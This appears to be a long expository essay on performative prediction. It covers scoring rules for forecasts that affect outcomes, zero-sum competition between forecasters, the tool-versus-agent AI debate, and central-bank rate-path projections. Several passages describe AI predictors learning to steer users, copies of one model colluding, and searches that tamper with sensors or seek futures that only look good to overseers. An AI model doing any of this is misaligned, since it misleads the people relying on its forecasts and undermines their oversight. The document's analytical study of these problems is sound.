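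This payment removes the incentive in the second impossibility result. When the firm switches products only after a forecast of at least 0.4, the false report of 0.4 now has an expected penalty of 0.0225, while the honest list has none. The guarantee holds as long as some list is correct for the responses that occur, even if the forecast doesn't act only through the listed responses.

But the payment does not solve Othman and Sandholm's original example. If the forecaster understates the first product's figure as 0.2, the firm launches the second, whose figure is correct, and her expected penalty is zero, the same as for an honest list. She no longer gains by misleading the firm, but she loses nothing either. The firm would have to launch each product some of the time for the false figure to raise her expected penalty.

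The estimate also needs at least two outcomes for every action that occurs, all under the same forecast. A hospital that uses one model for thousands of patients can easily collect them, but a newspaper that forecasts a run on a particular bank cannot. With only two outcomes, the estimate is very noisy. For a correct forecast of 0.5, it is either 0.25 or −0.25, while the expected penalty for reporting 0.2 instead is 0.09.

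### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson adds a second forecaster, which removes the need for both the lottery and the utility function. Each forecaster receives her own score minus her rival's, so the two payments always add up to zero. If one steers the firm to an easier question, her rival's score rises by as much as her own, so she gains nothing by it.

Suppose both forecasters know that the first product's true chance of success is 0.5 and the second's is 0.25. The firm believes the more favourable forecast for each product and launches the one that looks best. If one forecaster understates the first product's chance as 0.2 and the other is honest, the firm believes the 0.5 and launches that product. The forecaster who understated it then expects to lose 0.09 to the honest one. If both report 0.2, the firm launches the second product and each expects zero. But this isn't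 stable, because either could switch to 0.5, get the first product launched and expect to win 0.09.

Hudson's main theorem generalises the example. With at least two forecasters who know the true chances, the reader takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every forecaster is honest about that action. (In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report.) The reader needn't specify a utility function or take any action at random, but she must be able to say which of the forecast outcomes she prefers. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee this whatever the reader's preferences, as long as they are consistent. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

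The theorem also holds if the reader averages two forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, provided her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. When forecasters disagree, she may find it hard to stick to believing the more favourable forecast, since that means ignoring the other one.

Hudson's method works well for long lists of responses. The reader can split the possible actions in half, ask what would follow from continuing the search in each half, and keep the better one. Ten comparisons are enough to search the 1,024 combinations of ten responses mentioned earlier. However, the search finds only the best combination and doesn't fill in the other 1,023 entries of the map.

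### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, given eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random settings supplied the true probabilities. A simulated user chose an action at random, but was more likely to pick those with better predicted outcomes. During training, the predicting networks could learn from the effect of their predictions on the user's choice, so they could learn to steer it.

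Networks trained in the ordinary way did learn to steer the user's choices. They became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the user's results stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse a network's prediction for an action became, the more the network gained by keeping the user away from that action.

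Hudson trained other networks, each against a copy of itself, with payments that added up to zero. In one version the copy made identical predictions, and in another, randomly switching off parts of the network made the two predictions slightly different. In both versions, predictions kept getting more accurate across all actions, and the user's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as no longer training the network on the effects of its predictions. Competition between slightly different predictions removed the steering faster and more completely. The results did not change much with a different scoring rule, more competitors or a user who averaged the predictions. But the experiments used artificial data and a simulated user, and Hudson sees tests on real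 data as the next step.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Zero-sum payments give forecasters no reason to collude for a higher total score, because the total is always zero. But forecasters could still collude for other reasons, such as a bribe. If both report 0.2 for the first product, each earns zero, just as if both had been honest. Even a small bribe from the makers of the second product would then make colluding worthwhile, as long as neither forecaster broke the agreement to earn the extra 0.09. Two human rivals might well break it, but two copies of one AI model may be more likely to act alike.

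Hudson shows that coalitions can help when they seek only higher scores. With three or more forecasters and a reader who averages their reports, one honest forecaster may not be able to move the average far enough to correct the others. In the earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that the reader still takes the best action if groups of forecasters can coordinate, because the others can then all raise their scores by correcting a dishonest forecaster together. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) discusses zero-sum scoring alongside other payments for advice and lists collusion as a remaining problem.

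The assumption that all the forecasters know the truth is even more restrictive. Suppose one forecaster knows both chances, but her rival knows nothing and reports 0.5 for each product. The firm averages the two reports. If the informed forecaster is honest, the firm launches the first product, and both forecasters earn zero because the rival's 0.5 happens to be right for that product. If she understates the first product's chance as 0.2, the averages are 0.35 and 0.375. The firm then launches the second product, and she earns 0.06 because her rival's 0.5 is wrong for that one.

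The informed forecaster again steers the firm, but now towards questions where her advantage is greatest instead of towards easy ones. Hudson leaves open how far the assumption of equal knowledge can be relaxed. Training one model against a slightly altered copy keeps the difference in knowledge small, and this training caused no dishonesty in the experiment. Rival companies with different data would be a harder test.

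### Figures for the actions nobody takes

The payments described so far differ in which false figures they make costly. For the two products, a forecaster who publishes one false figure and is otherwise honest can expect these changes in her pay:

| Payment | Reports 0.2 for the first product (truth 0.5) | Reports 0.1 for the second product (truth 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | Gains 0.06 | No change |
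| Inverse-probability weights | Loses 0.09 | Loses 0.02 |
| Success plus accuracy bonus | Loses 0.24 | No change |
| Estimated error only | No change | No change |
| Own score minus an honest rival's | Loses 0.09 | No change |

Only the weights, which require the firm to launch each product some of the time, give the forecaster a reason to get the second figure right. A firm choosing which product to launch can mostly ignore this, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to publish the whole map, because other readers may rely on an entry the firm has dismissed.

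Competition sets some limit on errors in the other entries. If a forecaster is wrong enough about an action the reader would not otherwise take, her rival can make that action look best, get the reader to take it, and win. In the example, the rival would have to report more than 0.5 for the second product, an error of at least 0.25. Under the Brier score, the rival gains only if the first forecaster's error is larger than that, so the first forecaster can safely report any figure from 0 to 0.5. If the second product's true chance were 0.45, the safe range would be only 0.40 to 0.50. The limit is tight for actions that are almost as good as the best one and very loose for bad ones. A logarithmic score, which penalizes extreme errors more heavily, would raise the lower limit in the original example from 0 to about 0.08.

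Hudson proposes two ways to get honest reports on more of the map. In one, the reader always takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory, the only equilibrium is for the forecasters to report honestly about every action. They then agree, so the reader takes the best action. In practice, even a tiny error would create a disagreement and make her take an arbitrary action, so the rule seems too fragile to use.

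The second option is to randomise only among actions that the reader would accept if she knew the truth. If her method meets a few conditions, the forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions, and she never has to risk a disastrous one. The published map would then give reliable figures for the acceptable actions and reliably show that the rest are worse.

The same problem arises if a road authority uses the traffic service's private map to choose an announcement, because only the row for the announced number gets tested. The service can steer the authority by falsifying another row. The authority could randomise by occasionally announcing a different number, which is less disruptive than closing a road at random. But it would have to make some false announcements deliberately.

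### Disputed outcomes

All these payments depend on a record of what happened. For a traffic jam or a death the record is usually clear, but somebody has to judge whether a product launch "succeeded" or a policy "worked", and the forecaster's report may influence that judgement. Della Penna considers advisers whose reports a language model reads, acts on and later evaluates. It is fine for an adviser to influence the model's decision, but she should not be able to influence the evaluation that determines her pay.

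Della Penna gives a condition under which honesty remains the best policy:

γ > D + 2Lε.

γ is the amount an adviser would lose by misreporting if the verdict were independent of her report. D is the most she could gain from the decision, L is how much the verdict can change her pay, and ε is the most her report can shift the probability of a given verdict. Suppose a false figure costs her 0.09 (γ), her pay can vary by 1 (L), and she has no interest in the decision (D = 0). If her report can shift the chance of a favourable verdict by 0.05 (ε), then 2Lε is 0.10, which exceeds γ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

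Paying her ten times as much would help against a fixed outside interest, such as the bribe from the second product's makers, because it would raise γ but not D. It would not help against influence over the verdict, because L would grow as fast as γ. The payer would instead have to reduce ε, for example by having someone who hasn't seen the report judge the outcome.

### Predictors that learn only from old records

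The remedies are meant for forecasters whose reward depends on what happens after they report. But predictors like the one Bengio and colleagues propose learn only from a fixed body of data. Such a predictor cannot improve its training score by influencing anyone, because the outcomes in the data have already occurred. The term p(1 − p) is then the same for every candidate forecast, and an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule is enough to reward honest reporting.

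Boeken and colleagues show that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, fitting the model once gives a correct forecast for each response under three conditions. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the response, no hidden factor may affect both the response and the outcome, and every response must have some chance of occurring whatever the forecast. The fitted model is also performatively stable, and it is performatively optimal if the loss depends only on the forecast's error. The forecaster doesn't need to know how readers choose among the responses.

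For single forecasts, repeatedly retraining the predictor while holding the outcomes fixed at each step can lead to a self-consistent number. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage because, when there are several such numbers, the starting point rather than the score determines which one the predictor reaches.

Most of the remedies add little in this setting. Basing the reward only on the error ranks the candidate forecasts exactly as the Brier score does, since the difficulty is constant. Hudson found that competition with an identical copy trains the network in almost the same way as ignoring consequences does. Rewarding success doesn't apply, because the model's own advice did not produce the successes in the data. Inverse-probability weights can still help by giving rare responses more influence on the fit, but they can't make up for a response that never occurs in the records.

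But a predictor trained on old records could still steer, even if nobody trains it on the effects of its predictions. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or it might learn from history to aim for accuracy and then find, once in use, that it can influence events. Competition between models could also favour steering. A newspaper that never retrains its forecasting model, but replaces it whenever another has a better record, will tend to end up with a model that makes events more predictable. The newspaper could reduce this pressure by comparing the models on their estimated error instead of their raw scores, but it can estimate the error only for events that recur often enough under the same forecast.

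## Who chooses once the map is known

Even when the map is correct and honestly reported, somebody has to decide which of its outcomes to bring about. If the traffic service wants as few jams as possible, it can decide quickly. It finds the lowest chance of a jam on the map, 0.2, and announces a forecast that leads to it, such as 0.9. Drivers divert, and the road jams on one evening in five. The announcement achieves the service's goal, but it overstates the risk by 70 percentage points.

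### How a map becomes a plan

A response map and a preference over outcomes are together enough for a plan. Kim and Perdomo express the preference as a loss function ℓ(p, y), which gives the cost of announcing p when the outcome is y. For the traffic service, y is 1 if there is a jam and 0 if there isn't, so the expected cost of announcing p is

f(p) × ℓ(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) × ℓ(p, 0).

The best announcement is the p with the lowest cost. A service that announces whole percentages has to calculate only 101 costs to find it.

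The goal enters only through ℓ. With squared error, (p − y)², the service wants to be accurate and doesn't care whether the road jams. With a loss of y, it wants a clear road and doesn't care whether its forecast is true. A loss of 1 − y would suit the owner of a competing toll road, who profits from jams. All three can use the same map:

| Announcement | Chance of a jam | Expected squared error |
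|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.256 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

The service can also combine goals, for example by adding the chance of a jam to some multiple of the squared error. It will then announce 0.51 unless the multiple is above about 98. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 are almost equally accurate, so even a slight preference for clear roads is enough to make the service choose 0.51.

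Kim and Perdomo point out that most loss functions in ordinary prediction share the aim of accuracy, but when forecasts affect outcomes, their aims can be directly opposite. Their example has two types of people and two possible forecasts. Suppose, for instance, that half of a school's students work harder after an encouraging forecast and the other half after a warning. A student passes with probability 0.7 after the forecast that suits her and 0.3 after the other. A school that wants students to pass sends each one the forecast that suits her. Someone who wanted them to fail would use the same map to send each student the other forecast.

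The school cares only about passes, so it gives each group of students the forecast that leads more of them to pass. Most students who respond to encouragement pass if told they will pass and fail if told they will fail, so the school tells them they will pass, which turns out to be true. Students who respond to warnings make either forecast false, so the school tells them they will fail, and most of them pass.

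### What each choice does to honesty and trust

A forecast chosen purely for its effect is true only by luck, and drivers may discover that it is wrong. If the forecast chance of a jam is 0.9 on each of ten evenings and only two have jams, drivers can be almost certain that the forecasts were wrong, because a true chance of 0.9 would produce two or fewer jams less than once in a million times. Forecasts of 0.51 clear the road just as well and are much harder to recognize as wrong, because a true chance of 0.51 would produce two or fewer jams in ten evenings about 5% of the time.

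The plan fails once drivers stop believing the service. Suppose those drivers then stay on the main road. If half of all drivers no longer believe the service, the chance of a jam after a warning is 0.5. If none believe it, the chance is 0.8, so the forecast of 0.9 is nearly right only when nobody acts on it. By then, the service can also no longer warn drivers about a real accident.

However, a wrong forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster exaggerated. Accurate warnings about school dropout, for example, look wrong afterwards if the school's help works. An honest forecaster can protect herself by stating the condition, as in "an 80% chance of a jam if drivers stay on the main road". A forecaster who publishes 90% without a condition can't defend herself this way, because the road would have jammed less often than that even if everyone had ignored her.

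When several forecasts would each come true if published, the forecaster can choose the one whose effect they prefer without publishing a false figure. A newspaper that has lent money to the bank has a reason to forecast a 10% chance of a run, and one whose owner has bet against the bank's shares has a reason to forecast 90%. Either figure will be correct, so readers have to judge the newspaper by its interests instead of its record of accuracy. Rubi and Johannes mention online betting markets on whether a particular person would find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either might help make itself come true.

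Readers can't be relied on to reject a forecast that leads to a bad outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a trusted prediction that share prices will fall. Almost everyone would prefer prices to rise, but each investor who reads the forecast is better off selling, so prices fall.

A forecaster can stay honest most easily when someone else picks an action from a response-conditional table. For example, a road authority that controls the traffic lights can look up the chance of a jam for each share of drivers who stay on the main road, then divert as many as it likes without anyone announcing anything false. The forecaster may still be tempted to falsify a row to steer the authority, but she no longer has to mislead drivers to get a clear road. Residents of the side streets who dislike the result can complain to the authority, and the forecaster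 can go on to serve a later authority with different aims.

Reporting how an outcome depends on the forecast works only if somebody controls the response. A road authority can divert traffic, but a newspaper reader can't decide for all of a bank's depositors.

### The case for handing over the choice

If nobody outside the system chooses among self-consistent forecasts, the system still has to publish one. If it optimizes only its score, some accident of its training might determine whether a bank run becomes very likely or very unlikely. Rubi and Johannes would ideally like the system to pick the outcome that is better for humanity. But its designers would then have to give it the right values, which they had hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions.

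If the system reports how the outcome depends on the forecast, instead of giving a single forecast, a bank supervisor can choose which forecast to publish. She has a legal mandate, and a parliament or a court can ask her to justify her decision. The system doesn't have to judge whether a bank run would be bad.

Kim and Perdomo add a practical reason to separate the map from the goal. In earlier work on performative prediction, designers had to choose the loss function before training, and anyone with a different goal had to train a new model. With a map, officials can try out several goals and see which announcement each leads to before they announce anything.

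Declining to choose is not neutral either. Perdomo argues that people make social predictions to change things, as when they predict illness to cure it. A forecaster who aims only for calibration ignores differences between outcomes that her readers may care about a great deal.

But a supervisor can be held to account only if people know that she made a choice. People can argue about a government's distancing order because it is public. If a supervisor has a newspaper print 10% instead of 90%, readers see only a forecast that turns out to be right. Moving the choice from a machine to an official does little good if the official's choice is just as hard to see. The supervisor would need to record the map she had, the alternatives she rejected and her reasons, and show that record to someone.

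### Power over people without the map

The opposing view focuses on the people whose behaviour the map describes. A forecaster who knows how they will react to every possible announcement can, within limits, choose their behaviour by choosing what to announce, while they know only the figure she shows them.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure such influence. Let z(u) be the data about person u as things stand, and z_a(u) the data if the firm takes action a, such as deploying a certain model. The firm's performative power is

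P = max over a of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))],

where dist measures how different the two are. For the traffic service, dist could be 1 if a driver changes roads and 0 if she doesn't. If all drivers stay on the main road when they hear no forecast and all divert after a warning, then P is 1, the highest possible value. If half of them never listen to the service, P is 0.5.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, applicants change their features to get a better decision from a firm's algorithm. A monopoly has the most power to steer them, especially if it can treat each person differently. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to eliminate it. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little power has little to gain from steering, so it can do almost as well by learning from existing data.

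In the original traffic example, a single public forecast can only send all the drivers one way or all of them the other, but an app that shows each driver a different forecast can divert any share of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that older economic theory dealt with a central forecast for the whole economy, whereas a machine learning model influences people through a separate prediction for each of them. Drivers who see only their own forecasts would also find it harder to notice a pattern.

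The result about competition depends on people being able to leave, as a viewer can by switching to another video site. A depositor can't escape a newspaper's influence by cancelling her subscription, because other depositors still read it and their withdrawals can ruin her bank.

Performative power measures a forecaster's reach, not its knowledge. A service that every driver obeys still needs to know their threshold to steer them toward a particular outcome. A statistician who knows the threshold but has no audience can't influence anyone. The map is therefore most valuable to whoever already controls the announcement, and giving it only to them increases their advantage.

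### Tools and agents

A second objection is that a predictor becomes an agent once someone adds a search for the best entry. This worry goes back to a debate about "tool AI". In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a criticism of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He argued, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

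In Karnofsky's account, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences and other actions that scored well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason such a program would trick anyone, because it only has to display the result. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, instead of collecting it itself.

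With a response map, the first step is to search the 101 possible announcements. A tool would then show the road authority that announcing 0.9 leads to a clear road, along with the alternatives, while an agent would announce 0.9 to the drivers. The difference is smaller than it would be for a robot, because in both cases the program only displays text. Showing the figure to the drivers instead of the authority makes it an intervention rather than advice.

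The institute's side replied that a safe summary was harder to produce than it sounded. A plan for a complicated problem may rest on millions of steps, and a program that explains it must leave most of them out. To decide what to include, the program has to predict how its user will interpret each possible explanation. It is then choosing what to announce by the effect on the reader, which is the original problem again, with the authority now in the drivers' position. Unlike a two-row table, a map with thousands of entries needs a summary, so it has this problem.

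Gwern's later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Karnofsky's example of Google Maps to argue against him. People ask for directions to follow them, so a popular navigation service changes the traffic it describes. Drivers become what Gwern calls "appendages" of the tool, and each driver's best route can make traffic worse for everybody, even though Google Maps has no motive to cause this.

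Gwern first argues, on economic grounds, that users will not keep a human in charge of the choice for long. If checking by a person takes up half the time of each decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process. People also check less as they come to trust the answers. In chess tournaments where humans played with computer assistance, the human players at first improved on the programs, but by about 2007 their losses increasingly came from their own mistakes. Gwern also mentions YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned which videos to recommend.

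The essay gives more weight to a second argument, that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out. The earlier search for the drivers' threshold is a small example. If the service had picked its announcements at random, only about one in 50 would have fallen within 0.01 of the threshold. But a service that chooses its announcements in order to learn is already acting on the drivers.

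Karnofsky had anticipated the economic pressure, at least in the form of a race for power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would probably ignore any theory of safe agents, so the remedy was to stop people from releasing them. That is a fair answer to the institute, but it concedes that an AI remains a tool only as long as its owners want it to.

The pressure varies by setting. A government considering distancing can take a few days to read two figures and argue about them, but a navigation app that sends millions of drivers a new figure every few minutes can't ask an official about each one. Human choice is therefore likely to disappear first from fast, personal forecasts. Personal treatment also gives a firm the most power in the model of Hardt and colleagues.

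### What a search can find

To keep the advantages of a predictor while avoiding agents, Hubinger and colleagues suggest treating large language models as predictors of the world and asking them, for instance, what human researchers would write under favourable conditions. They think such a predictor could compete with agents up to the level of a group of very capable people, because it can predict the plans those people would make. Beyond that level, they expect agents to do better.

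They see self-fulfilling predictions as a major difficulty for this approach. In a footnote, they consider rewarding the model for predictions that lead to desirable outcomes, but reject the idea because "then you're effectively just building an agent". The same objection applies to a model that maps how the outcome depends on its forecast and is also given a preference among the outcomes.

They also explain why a search for the best outcome is more dangerous than a single question. A predictor learns to predict what its sensors will show. Someone who keeps picking the action after which the cameras show the largest number of happy people may end up with one that only makes people look happy. The traffic service has a similar weakness if its map gives the chance that road sensors will report a jam. Comparing "stay" with "divert" is harmless, but a search through every possible action would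 eventually reach switching off the sensors.

A larger table is riskier even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose each entry has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error large enough to make it look like the best one. A table with two entries has about a 1 in 500 chance of containing such an error, while a table with 1,000 entries has about a 63% chance, and the search will choose an entry with such an error if there is one. Asking people to approve the result gives limited protection. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if people reject predicted futures that look bad, a model that seeks predictable outcomes has an incentive to find ones that look good to them, and people are poor judges of the distant future.

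A minister who compares two rows of the map and gives an order is the agent, and she understands her options. If a program instead searches a million plans and she approves the one it ranks highest, she has the same legal responsibility but much less control. These details seem more important than whether to call the result an "agent".

Bengio and colleagues, whose design keeps the map inside the system, do not claim to have settled who chooses. Their safety argument covers only the Predictor, and they state that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". If a system needs agency, they want the Scaffold to supply it. They also set aside the case of people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm. A more accurate map would make their plans more effective, so as Predictors become more honest, it matters more who may use the map.

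### A public map and a private one

Publishing the map might seem the obvious way to share the power it gives. In the traffic example this works rather well. Suppose a jam costs everyone on the main road 30 minutes and the detour always costs 12. The chance of a jam is 0.2 + 0.6s, where s is the share of drivers who stay, and without any forecast they all stay:

| Who has the table | Share who stay | Chance of a jam | Average loss |
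|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All | 0.8 | 24 minutes |
| One driver | Almost all | 0.8 | 24 minutes (12 for her) |
| Every driver | One third | 0.4 | 12 minutes |
| An authority that assigns roads | One sixth | 0.3 | 11.5 minutes |

If only one driver has the table, she takes the detour and saves 12 minutes. If all drivers have it, they switch roads until both take the same time, and everybody saves 12 minutes. The first driver loses her advantage over the others but is no worse off.

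An authority that kept the table secret could do slightly better by leaving only a sixth of the drivers on the main road. Those drivers would lose 9 minutes each and the rest would lose 12, saving an average of 30 seconds per driver. Drivers on the detour would want to return if they knew the main road was faster, so the authority would have to force them to stay away or mislead them, perhaps through an app that showed five drivers in six an exaggerated warning. The gain could be larger with other numbers, but an authority that wants to keep a map secret should at least have to show how much the public benefits from the secrecy.

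Publishing the response map also makes false announcements less effective. A driver who has seen the original map knows that the road is usually clear after an announcement of 0.9. If she expects the others to divert as usual, she should stay, and if enough drivers reason this way, the road jams again. The service can then no longer clear the road by exaggerating the forecast, but the published map is also no longer accurate, for the reasons given earlier.

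The case for publication is weaker for the bank. If a supervisor published all three self-consistent forecasts, depositors would learn that a run could happen even if the bank's finances stayed the same, and some might withdraw their money. She can't use the map to check whether they would, because it only describes reactions to single figures. But if she keeps the map secret, a speculator who works it out can use a loud enough rumour to push the figure towards 90% without depositors knowing what is happening.

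She could compromise by showing the map to auditors straight away and to the public once the danger has passed. That would suit a bank run, which is over after a few days and may never recur in the same form. It would not work for the traffic service, because drivers react much the same way from one day to the next, so people could use yesterday's map to work out today's.

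## How a projection is made for each interest-rate path

A central bank can use a response-conditional forecast better than most readers because the response is the interest rate, which the bank sets. Its staff can estimate inflation under each *rate path*, an assumed future course of that rate. But households and firms read the forecasts too. If they expect higher inflation, they ask for higher wages and charge higher prices, which raises inflation whatever rate the bank sets. The forecast therefore also affects inflation through these expectations, which a list of rate paths leaves out, so the theorem of Boeken and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a correct list exists.

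The staff start with recent data and assumptions about things the bank doesn't control, such as the oil price. They then put a rate path into a model of how borrowing costs affect spending and how spending affects prices. The model also includes people's expectations, because a firm that sets its prices for a year cares about inflation during that year. In many models, the staff solve for expectations that match the model's own forecast, which makes the forecast for each rate path self-consistent.

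### Three baselines and the paths beside them

The bank has to choose one rate path for its main projection. Witmer and Jain (2026), in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, compare the practices of nine central banks, which have used three main assumptions:

| Rate path | Where it comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Today's rate, held for the whole period | Often nobody expects it |
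| Market-implied | The rates investors expect, judging by market prices | The bank may intend something else |
| The bank's own | The rates that staff or policymakers think appropriate | Readers may take it for a promise |

A projection based on the market path gives an indirect signal about policy. If inflation is still above target at the end of the projection, the bank will probably raise the rate further than investors expect. Witmer and Jain doubt that everyone would understand this signal. They also cite Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He objected that if policymakers disagree with the market path, a projection based on it may not be their best forecast of the economy.

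When the bank uses its own path, the staff solve for the rate and inflation together instead of taking the rate as an input. To do this, they add a *reaction function* to their model, which is a rule for how the bank changes the rate as the economy changes. But this rule may not describe how the policymakers decide. Witmer and Jain note that a committee can agree on the outlook for inflation without agreeing on a path, partly because several paths can stimulate the economy equally.

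Bernanke also recommended publishing alternative rate paths beside the baseline so that readers can compare their effects. The staff change only the rate path and keep their other assumptions the same. If the bank's rule also changes the rate in an oil-shock scenario, readers can see how the bank might react, but they can't tell how much of the change in inflation comes from the rate.

### A fixed point in every row

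A small example shows what the staff have to solve. Suppose inflation, in per cent, is

1 + 0.5F − 0.5(i − 3),

where F is the published forecast and i is the interest rate. People who believe the forecast expect inflation of F, and half of what they expect feeds into actual inflation. Each extra point on the rate also lowers inflation directly by half a point.

If the bank announces a rate of 3% and people believe it, the inflation forecast F is correct when F = 1 + 0.5F, so F = 2. If it announces 4% and people believe it, F = 0.5 + 0.5F, so F = 1. But if the bank raises the rate to 4% without warning, people still expect 2% inflation, and actual inflation is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5%.

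| Interest rate | Inflation if people believe the path and forecast | Inflation if people still expect 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 4% | 1% | 1.5% |

Each row has its own fixed point, because its figure depends on whether people believe rates will follow that path. The circularity therefore remains when the bank lists several rates, and the bank has to solve the problem once for each rate.

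As with a single forecast, the bank must also know how many people will believe the announcement. If half believe the 4% path and its forecast, while the rest still expect 2%, the correct forecast is about 1.33%.

The three baselines can give very different inflation forecasts for the same economy. Suppose today's interest rate is 2.5%, investors expect a rate of 4%, and the bank wants inflation of 2%. If people believe whichever path the bank uses, the constant rate gives an inflation forecast of 2.5% and the market path gives 1%. The bank's own path is a rate of 3%, because that gives an inflation forecast of 2%.

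The market-based forecast may change once the bank publishes it. Investors who see a forecast of 1% and know that the target is 2% have a reason to expect a rate below 4%. If they lower their expectation to 3%, the forecast rises to 2%, and the market path then matches the bank's own.

### The Lucas critique

A statistician who studied only unannounced rate changes in this economy would find that raising the rate by one percentage point lowers inflation by half a point. Her estimate would be right for unannounced changes, but she would forecast 1.5% inflation for an announced rate of 4%, when inflation would actually be 1%.

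Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a general criticism of this kind. Economists at the time fitted many equations to past data, put in alternative policies and compared the results. The equations summarised how people had decided what to spend, invest and charge. Those decisions depended on people's expectations, which in turn depended on past policy. Using the same equations for a new policy therefore assumes that people still expect the old one. Lucas concluded that such simulations could "in principle, provide no useful information" about the actual effects of alternative policies.

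One of Lucas's examples is household spending, which depends on the income people expect over the long run. Suppose that most past changes in income were temporary, and households spent 10 cents of each extra dollar. A model fitted to those years would predict the same response to a permanent tax cut, although households might spend 90 cents of each dollar if they knew that the extra income would last. (The figures are invented.)

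Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well in the short run. But forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, rarely used pre-1947 data, and adjusted their forecasts after a run of errors. These habits make sense if people's behaviour drifts over time, and they can keep short-term errors small even when the model is useless for comparing long-term policies.

In a 2015 interview with the Richmond Fed, Eric Leeper, an economist who later worked on the problem, described two unhelpful reactions to the critique. Some economists decided they couldn't analyze policy at all with models fitted to past data. Others built new models from assumptions about individual decisions and then trusted those models to fine-tune the economy. Leeper thought it more constructive to ask which parts of a model economists can still trust after an unexpected policy change.

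### When a surprise is small enough

Leeper and Zha (2003) tried to answer that question in *Modest policy interventions*. They separate the *direct effects* of a policy change, which occur while people think the bank is behaving as usual, from the effects of people changing their minds about how it behaves. A model fitted to a period of stable policy captures only the direct effects. Leeper and Zha call a change modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about the kind of policy in place.

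The bank can't observe those beliefs, so Leeper and Zha use the size of the direct effect as a warning sign. They divide that effect by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary policy surprises have had over the same horizon. A result near or above 2 suggests that people may notice something unusual. In the inflation example, suppose surprise rate changes have a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. An unannounced rise of a quarter of a point then scores 1, and one of a full point scores 4.

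Leeper and Zha tested the idea in a simulated economy with two kinds of policy, in which the money supply grew by about 3% or 13% a year. People could see how fast money was growing but had to infer which policy was in force. At first they were 98% sure that it was the slow one. The bank then increased money growth in one of two ways that added up to the same total:

| Intervention | Direct effect on output after four years | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
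|---|---|---|
| Small increase in each of 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Large increase in each of 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The effects are measured in standard deviations of the usual direct effect. The small, persistent increase convinced people that policy had changed, and their reaction eliminated the gain in output that a model of direct effects would have predicted. The large increase also changed people's beliefs, but they returned to their earlier beliefs soon after it ended. So a rate path that stays slightly above normal for years may be harder to forecast than a sharp rise that lasts a few months.

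The warning can also be false. When Leeper and Zha made the two policies more similar, basing them on American money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the persistent increase still scored 3.32 for output, even though people hardly changed their beliefs and the direct effects gave almost the right forecast. Using a model fitted to American data, they also found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

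This justifies using an ordinary statistical model for a path the bank follows without announcing. It doesn't settle what the bank should publish for a path it would announce in advance, because people would then react before the rate changed.

### Paths that people see coming

Laséen and Svensson (2011) developed a method for announced paths in models where households and firms look ahead, such as Ramses, the main model of Sweden's central bank. The method adds a series of future deviations to the bank's usual rule, sized so that the rate follows the desired path. People in the model know about all the deviations from the start and believe the bank will carry them out.

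How much this changes the answer can be seen in a standard textbook model, which McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use to introduce a newer method. With simple numbers chosen for this illustration, its two equations for the private sector are

output = next output − (rate − next inflation)

inflation = 0.5 × output + next inflation.

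All four variables are deviations from their normal levels, and "next" marks the value people expect for the next period. People spend more now if they expect higher output later or if the interest rate is low compared with expected inflation.

Suppose the bank lowers the rate by one point for three periods, and then everything returns to normal. If it announces all three cuts at the start, the forecaster works backwards from the last period. If each cut is a surprise, people always expect the next period to be normal.

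| Period | Rate | Inflation if the bank announces the path | Inflation if each cut is a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | +1.75 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The two projections have the same rate path, but inflation in the first period differs by almost four points. These numbers exaggerate the difference. Economists have long suspected that such models overstate the effect of promises about the distant future, which they call the forward guidance puzzle. A bank that uses the announced version for a long path may therefore publish an absurd forecast, even though it is correct in the bank's model.

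### One rate path, several inflation paths

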